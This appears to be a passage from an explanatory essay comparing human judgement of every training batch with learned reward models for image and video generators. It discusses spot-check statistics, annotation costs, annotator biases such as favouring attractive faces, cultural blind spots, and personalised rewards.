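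If the reward keeps changing in response to the generator, the generator cannot exploit one mistake for long. But these image methods treat every newly generated picture as a bad example, even the excellent ones, so the reward comes to measure how closely a picture resembles the reference collection. It therefore reflects the taste of whoever chose that collection. If they chose only dramatic sunsets, the reward may penalize a good picture of a lighthouse in fog, and no human vote will correct it.

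#### Matching the data to the generator

*Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatch before training starts. Each reward model scores one quality, such as whether a picture looks like an oil painting. For each quality, the original generator makes thousands of pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair start from the same prompt and noise, but one has a request for the quality added. A program then compares real labelled pictures with these pairs to find the real ones that resemble what the generator can produce. Fitting the reward model uses those pictures more often, but includes others for variety.

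The program also looks for real pictures with similar content but opposite labels. If most oil paintings in the data show ships, the reward model might learn to reward ships. Including a photograph of a ship, labelled as not an oil painting, trains the model to respond to the paint instead.

Weng and colleagues used a separate network to measure how strongly each quality appeared before and after training. For muscular people, the score rose from 51.8 before training to 57.3 with an ordinary reward model and 62.9 with theirs. For oil paintings, it rose from 51.3 to 74.5 and 76.1, respectively. A reward model fitted only to the generator's own pictures did worse than the ordinary one, scoring 55.0 for muscular people and 67.1 for oil paintings. Pictures that resemble the generator's output are therefore not enough without reliable labels, because a picture made from a prompt for an oil painting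 may not look like one.

Weng and colleagues freeze the reward model before training begins, so it matches only the original generator. They acknowledge that the mismatch can grow as training changes the generator's pictures. A supervisor could repeat the matching with a later saved copy of the generator and refit the reward model, but Weng and colleagues do not test whether this would help.

They do limit how hard training pursues the frozen score. If R is the raw score, the generator receives

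−η · ln(1 + exp((T − R)/η))

where T is a target level and η sets how gradually the reward flattens out. With T at 2 and η at 1, raising the raw score from 0 to 2 is worth 1.43, from 2 to 4 it is worth 0.57, and from 4 to 6 only 0.11. Weng and colleagues set T so that a quarter of the real examples of the quality score above it. In effect, they define how much like an oil painting is enough. A supervisor who could revise T after seeing the results would be on the loop in the anticipatory sense.

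For a video generator trained to produce anime, the limit reduced the strength of the style from 69.5 to 68.7 and raised the average VideoScore2 rating from 3.91 to 4.00. Both measures are automatic, and viewers might not notice such small differences.

Weng and colleagues chose among saved copies using the separate network, which never served as a reward. That is better than trusting the reward itself. But the network measures only the requested quality, so it could select a copy whose pictures have a very strong oil-painting look and badly drawn hands. A supervisor who chooses a copy this way still has to check everything else about the pictures.

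### What a spot check can miss

Suppose a supervisor looks at 100 random pictures after an update, and 1% of the generator's pictures have a serious defect. The chance that none of the 100 has such a defect is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. She would need to look at about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one defective picture.

If 1% of a generator's images have a defect such as a deformed hand, a reviewer who checks a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of getting none with the defect. If she overlooks three in ten of the defects, her chance of noticing none rises to about 50%. Noticing one may not be enough, because a single deformed hand looks like bad luck, and the chance that the sample contains at least two is only 26%. At the same rate, a generator that makes a million images a day would produce 10,000 with the defect.

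Choosing pictures carefully can help a supervisor more than checking a larger number. Suppose one prompt in ten asks for an illustration, and a fifth of the resulting pictures now look like photographs. The fault affects 2% of all pictures, so a supervisor who checks 20 at random has about a 67% chance of missing it. If she checks 20 pictures from illustration prompts instead, that chance falls to about 1%.

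This requires her to suspect where the fault is. A random sample is less efficient, but it can turn up faults that nobody suspected. The Arena audit searched among pictures that had failed, which is efficient as long as the judge can recognise a failure. A sensible supervisor would look at some random pictures, some from prompts with known difficulties, and some that the judge or reward model scored highly. The last group matters most for reward hacking, because training will produce more pictures like those.

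### Relying on the score and finding faults late

A rising score can also affect how people judge the pictures. A supervisor who has just seen the graph may dismiss an odd-looking hand as an exception, or assume that the score reflects something she missed. To guard against this, she could judge the samples before looking at the graph, and have a colleague mix pictures from different updates so that she doesn't know which are the latest. Both precautions are quick, but nobody in these experiments measured how much they would help.

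Faults that grow gradually are the hardest to catch in time. Suppose a supervisor checks 100 random pictures every 30 updates, and a fault appears in 0.1% of pictures at update 30, 0.5% at update 60, 1% at update 90 and 3% at update 120. There is a 55% chance that her first two checks contain no example of the fault, and a 20% chance that her first three contain none. By the fourth, she has almost certainly seen an example, but if she first notices the fault then, training has been building on it for 90 updates.

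A developer who finds a fault can go back to an earlier copy of the generator, but has to decide which one. The copy from update 60, for example, has less of the fault but also less of the genuine improvement made since then. Looking through the old samples may not help, because the generator could already have had the fault even if none of 100 pictures showed it. She can check by generating several hundred new pictures with each saved copy, using the prompts that now cause trouble. This requires the program to have kept the copies, so a developer has to decide how often to save them before anyone knows what will go wrong.

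## What each arrangement costs and whose taste it learns

If people score every sample, their time limits how much training a project can do. A learned reward removes most of that limit, but people still have to supply the votes it learns from, and the generator then picks up those people's taste.

### Hours of human judgement

One person would need 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, to judge every picture in a FLUX.2-dev run by Ban and colleagues at five seconds per picture. Each of the run's 150 updates used 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts. Those 1,152 pictures, as many as HERO's evaluators judged in the whole hand task, would take one person 96 minutes to judge.

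If 100 people worked at once, they could judge each batch in about a minute and add only two and a half hours to the run, but the developer would still have to pay for 240 hours of work. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CulturalFrames*, paid raters $10 to $15 an hour, so the work would cost $2,400 to $3,600 at that rate. More detailed questions cost more. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, paid $22.50 for answers to several questions about each of about 50 pictures, which took 37 minutes on average. At that price, 45 cents per picture, judging the run would cost about $78,000.

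Developers also need more than one run. Ban and colleagues report results from about 20 training runs on FLUX.2-dev alone, which would have taken people about 4,800 hours to judge.

Rating the same number of five-second video clips would take 480 hours if a rater plays each clip once and takes another five seconds to decide, or 720 hours if she plays each clip twice. A video run would probably use smaller groups, though. With four clips per prompt, as in Wang and colleagues' HunyuanVideo runs, and otherwise the same settings, there would be 28,800 clips, which would take 80 hours to rate playing each clip once.

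The table uses five seconds per judgement, except for video, where it uses ten:

| Work | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One of HERO's four smaller tasks | 512 | 0.7 |
| HERO's hand task | 1,152 | 1.6 |
| Votes for a small reward model | 10,000 | 14 |
| Votes for a medium-sized reward model | 100,000 | 139 |
| One run on the scale of Arena's, with people judging every picture | 172,800 | 240 |
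| The same run with five-second clips | 172,800 | 480 |
| Votes for the full Arena reward model | About 5 million | About 6,900 |

If Arena had paid for its votes at the same rate, the full dataset would have cost as much as 29 runs with people judging every picture. But Arena's voters were unpaid, and a developer may not need as many votes. In Ban and colleagues' test with checklists and a VLM judge, 100,000 votes gave about three quarters of the full dataset's improvement. Those votes would take fewer hours than judging a single run, and the developer could reuse them. Ban and colleagues used their full reward model for both FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4.

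Judging every batch takes much less human work when the aim is narrow. Hiranaka and colleagues say a reward model typically needs over 100,000 training samples, whereas HERO used 512 judgements to improve the results for one prompt. But repeating this for each of the 10,000 prompts in the Arena run would take 5.12 million judgements, about as many as the votes used for the Arena reward model.

A reward model takes little time to run by comparison. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 0.21 seconds per image for its model. At that speed, the model could score all 172,800 pictures one after another in about ten hours.

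Supervision takes time too. At five seconds per item, a person would need 42 minutes to look at 100 pictures from each of five saved copies, and 253 hours to check the 182,000 questions in the Arena run's checklist for requested content. But Ban and colleagues found that training on 1,000 prompts with PickScore gave a win rate of 0.566, compared with 0.581 for 10,000 prompts. A developer who used the smaller set would therefore probably lose little, and someone could check all its questions in about 25 hours.

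### Whose judgements they are

Some widely used reward models reflect the choices of very few people. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 annotators for HPSv2's dataset, which works out at about 14,000 comparisons each. The second version of Pick-a-Pic had about 5,000 users, who made about 200 each.

Paid annotators work under instructions, so their labels reflect the priorities of whoever wrote those instructions as well as their own taste. Volunteers follow their own taste, but they are people who choose to spend time comparing generated pictures. Developers also choose which prompts to use for training. Ban and colleagues removed non-English prompts from their training set, so the generator was trained only on English ones, regardless of who had voted.

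A narrow group can still give representative answers to broad questions. Parthasarathy and colleagues used AI researchers' judgements to calculate Elo ratings for 14 generators, and these had a correlation of 0.87 with ratings from ImgSys, a larger public comparison site. But generators can differ a great deal in quality, so two groups might agree on which generator is better and still choose different pictures from the same generator.

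#### Attractive faces

People from different groups can also share a bias. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by fidelity or quality and others by aesthetic preference. The participants then rated how attractive each face was.

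Even among the real photographs, participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive. This tendency was weaker, but still present, when the instructions asked about fidelity. Flattering light could make a photograph look both better in quality and more attractive, but Mannering and colleagues assume that the real photographs were of comparable fidelity.

They also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. When the AI-generated faces were more attractive, they finished 124 Elo points ahead of the real faces, which means winning about 67 of 100 comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 Elo points, but the average difference in attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points out of 100 instead of 34.

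Reward models trained on human votes showed the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as a pointed nose or pale skin. Scores from PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and MPS, another preference model, correlated most strongly with the "attractive" edit, at 0.49 to 0.68. ImageReward's scores correlated with that edit at only 0.30, and more strongly with three other attributes. ImageReward's annotators had instructions about fidelity, agreement with the prompt and harmlessness. These may have reduced the bias, but the model also differs from the others in its data and backbone.

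Putting a person in the loop of every update would not remove this bias, because she would probably share it. Careful instructions might reduce it under either arrangement.

### Disagreement between groups

Two groups' average judgements can differ little even when individuals disagree a lot. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the harmfulness of 1,000 generated pictures. A random woman's score was higher than a random man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest group compared with the oldest.

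Overall agreement between raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This was partly because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose pictures on which earlier raters had disagreed. The study also concerns harm, and people might divide differently over beauty. Still, it suggests that a developer who recruits equal numbers from each group will not capture most of the disagreement, because so much of it lies within groups.

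Culture can affect which faults people notice. Nayak and colleagues generated pictures of social customs in ten countries and had three people from the relevant country rate each one. A picture of a Hindu wedding might show the bride and groom but leave out the sacred fire. A checklist written only from the prompt would not catch this, because the prompt did not mention the fire. Raters in Japan and Iran mostly complained about unstated details, such as missing rituals or clothing. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned things the prompt did state.

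UnifiedReward's scores for agreement with the prompt correlated at 0.31 with these raters' judgements, not far below the 0.38 between one rater and another. For the overall rating, the figures were 0.28 and 0.42. HPSv2 did relatively poorly on the overall rating, and Nayak and colleagues suggest that its annotators and prompts were not diverse enough. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation* addresses this with a reward model for unstated cultural expectations, whose scores correlated at 0.53 with human judgements in its own tests. Its developers have not yet used it to train a generator.

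Optimising pictures against a reward model can make its biases visible. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a program adjusted pictures to raise their HPS or ImageReward scores, and pictures of people from diverse groups converged towards White subjects. Optimising for PickScore increased exposed skin more than optimising for any other reward tested. The voters may not be the only cause, since the pictures and prompts used to fit a reward model can also introduce bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) offers a way to test a reward model for such biases, using pictures made from prompts that name different ethnicities and genders.

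#### When an average suits neither group

Suppose two equally large groups rate three versions of the lighthouse out of ten. One group loves thick fog, and the other wants clear air:

| Picture | Fog lovers | Clear-air lovers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Clear air | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Light haze | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A generator trained on the average would learn to draw light haze, which is nobody's favourite. Everyone would get a picture they rate 5.5, although the generator can draw a separate picture for each group that the group would rate 9.

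Votes can produce a different failure. If the fog lovers make up 60% of voters, thick fog wins 60% of its comparisons with every other picture and gets the highest score. The generator then learns to draw thick fog, and the other 40% get the picture they like least. A million more votes from the same population would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

### Rewards fitted to one person

With a personal reward model, each group would get the lighthouse picture it prefers. The user supplies some examples of her taste, and the model predicts her judgements so that she does not have to rate every new picture.

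*Personalize at Test Time* combines several existing reward models, using a person's votes to set each one's weight. This needs little data because there are only a few weights to learn. The combination predicted users' choices better than the best single reward model. But it can express only tastes that at least one of the models measures, so it could not learn that a user likes fog if none of their scores responded to fog.

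Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings from roughly 200 people, with 15 people rating each picture. Their model takes the picture, the prompt, the user's demographic details and a code for the user's taste. For a new user, it estimates the code from 15 of her ratings. It then picked the picture she rated higher in 66.3% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives a picture the same score for every user.

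The difference is clearer for pairs on which users disagreed, where a shared score can be right only half the time. The model was right 61.4% of the time for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users. Participants rated 365 pictures on average, which takes about half an hour at five seconds each. Fifteen ratings take just over a minute but provide much less information about a person's taste.

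Maerten and colleagues then asked six of the users whether they could see the benefit. A language model repeatedly rewrote prompts, and the program kept the version whose picture scored highest. The generator's weights did not change. In 7,650 blind comparisons, the pictures received these Elo scores:

| Pictures chosen to suit | Elo score |
|---|---|
| The viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| Another user's taste | 1038 |
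| Nobody (original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |

Nearly half of the improvement over the original remained when the program aimed at someone else's taste, so much of what the model learned was common to several people. Aiming at the viewer's own taste added another 27 points, a modest gain that means these pictures would win about 54 of 100 comparisons with pictures meant for someone else. Six users are too few to show how this gain would vary across a population.

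Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, report a larger advantage. Their vision-language model, PIGReward, writes explanations of a user's earlier choices, infers what the user cares about, and scores new pictures by those criteria. On their own test, it predicted 84.9% of choices, compared with 67.9% for UnifiedReward, which has no information about the user.

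Both percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 or 106 pairs, so the gap between them is uncertain. Lee and colleagues also removed sets of pictures that seemed unlikely to divide people. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward reached 63.8%, while an ordinary vision-language model given the same earlier choices reached 61.5%. Personal information probably helps most when the pictures differ in ways that people disagree about.

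### The case for judging every batch

The argument for keeping people in the loop of every update runs roughly as follows:

1. Training changes what the generator draws, so judgements of the current pictures are more relevant than stored votes on older ones.
2. A person who knows what she wants can judge pictures against that aim directly, whereas a reward model can only estimate it.
3. A generator learns best from the most relevant and accurate judgements.
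4. So people should judge every batch.

Stored votes become less relevant as the generator is updated, but a single update usually changes the pictures only slightly. A developer could get most of the benefit of new votes by collecting them every 30 updates and refitting the reward model.

An evaluator who is also the user has the advantage of knowing what they want. The person who wanted a train window in front of her mountains could recognise it at once, while PickScore did not help. A hired rater has to guess what someone else wants, and even a conscientious one can mistake one quality for another, as Mannering and colleagues' participants apparently did when they ranked faces for fidelity.

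How much a generator learns from judgements depends on their number as well as their accuracy. The value of n yes-or-no labels with accuracy p is roughly proportional to n · (2p − 1)². If a person is right 80% of the time, 512 of their labels are about as useful as 184 perfect ones. If a reward model is right only 65% of the time, 172,800 of its labels are about as useful as 15,600 perfect ones. This holds only if the errors are random. If the reward model consistently overrates fog, scoring more pictures will not correct the error, and the person's 512 labels may be more useful.

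### The case for supervising a learned reward

The opposite argument begins with the needs of a general-purpose generator:

1. Such a generator has to learn from more pictures than people can reasonably judge during training.
2. A reward model gives the same picture the same score every time, whereas people tire and disagree.
3. Once fitted, a reward model can serve many runs at little extra cost.
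4. Supervisors can find and correct its mistakes.
5. So people should build and supervise the reward instead of scoring every batch.

The need for scale depends on the aim. The case for it is convincing when a generator must handle 10,000 varied prompts, but HERO's evaluators improved the output for one prompt with less than an hour of labelling.

A reward model's consistency is useful only when its scores are right. Two raters who disagree about a face may cancel out each other's errors, but a reward model that favours attractive faces repeats that bias in every batch. Mannering and colleagues found that generators optimised for human preference drew younger and more feminine faces, sometimes even when the prompt asked for an unattractive face.

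Reusing a reward model saves money but extends the influence of the original voters. Every generator trained against PickScore learns from the same group's choices, including their choices about pictures from 2023. A reward model can also stop working on newer material, as VideoScore did, so the developer has to budget for new votes.

Supervisors can correct only the errors they notice, and they may miss some because the sample is small or because they lack the relevant knowledge. An engineer who has never seen a Hindu wedding could look at a thousand generated pictures of one without noticing that the sacred fire is absent. A developer can reduce this problem by having people from the relevant group check the samples, which takes far less of their time than judging every batch.

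Judging every batch therefore makes the most sense when one person has a narrow aim, because she is the authority on it and a few hundred judgements may be enough. A learned reward is more practical for a generator that the public will use, but the developer still has to decide whose votes to collect and has to keep collecting them.

### Asking people about selected pictures

A mixed design lets a reward model score most pictures and sends people the ones it is likely to misjudge. If people saw 5% of the pictures in the Arena run, they would judge about 58 per update, or 8,640 in all, in 12 hours instead of 240. This 95% reduction in time follows entirely from the assumed 5% share. An experiment would have to show whether the generator ends up as good as one trained with more human judgement.

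Choosing which pairs of pictures to ask people about is hard because the reward model's uncertainty is not a reliable guide. When it predicts a 50% chance for each picture, people may simply be divided, as with fog and clear air, and more votes on that pair would then teach the model little.

Fitting several reward models to different samples of votes helps distinguish uncertainty in the models from an even split in people's preferences. If five models predict a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance that people will prefer one picture to another, they have learned different things from the data, and a new vote on that pair can help resolve the disagreement. If all five predict 50%, the pictures are probably about equally popular.

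This rule can still miss reward hacking, because all five models may share a mistake and give a bad picture a high score. The program should also select pictures unlike any that people have judged, perhaps by comparing their features with those of the labelled pictures. A few randomly chosen pictures would help check both rules.

Related methods are already in use. Maerten and colleagues mention MultiBO, a human-in-the-loop method that uses Bayesian optimisation to learn a user's taste from her choices among several pictures. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model's predictions and their uncertainty to decide what to try next.

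The human evaluation of VideoReward's generator used a simpler form of selection, in which a third annotator judged only the clips on which the first two disagreed. If annotators agreed about 65% of the time, as ImageReward's did, this would take 2.35 judgements per comparison instead of three, or 22% fewer. The Arena audit also focused on selected pictures. Neither project measured how much human work its selection saved or what it missed.

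### Comparing them at the same label budget

The experiments with D3PO, HERO and the Arena reward model do not compare the two arrangements at an equal label budget. In HERO's comparison with D3PO, people judged every batch in both methods. In its comparison with DDPO and PickScore, HERO used 512 new judgements for one prompt, while PickScore was trained on more than half a million earlier votes on a wide range of prompts.

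Yoon and colleagues' experiment with pictures of tench comes closest. Collecting the same number of labels in three rounds worked better than collecting them all at the start. But a learned reward steered the generator in both versions, so the result supports updating the reward model but doesn't show whether people should judge every batch.

A direct test could give each arrangement 10,000 judgements from the same group of people. In one run, they would judge every batch until they had made all 10,000. In another, their judgements would train a reward model, which could then score as many pictures as the developer wanted. A third run could use half the judgements at the start and half on selected pictures during training. Other people from the same group would then compare the finished generators without knowing which was which. The test should include both a single prompt and a broad set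 of prompts, since the label arithmetic suggests the result will differ between the two.
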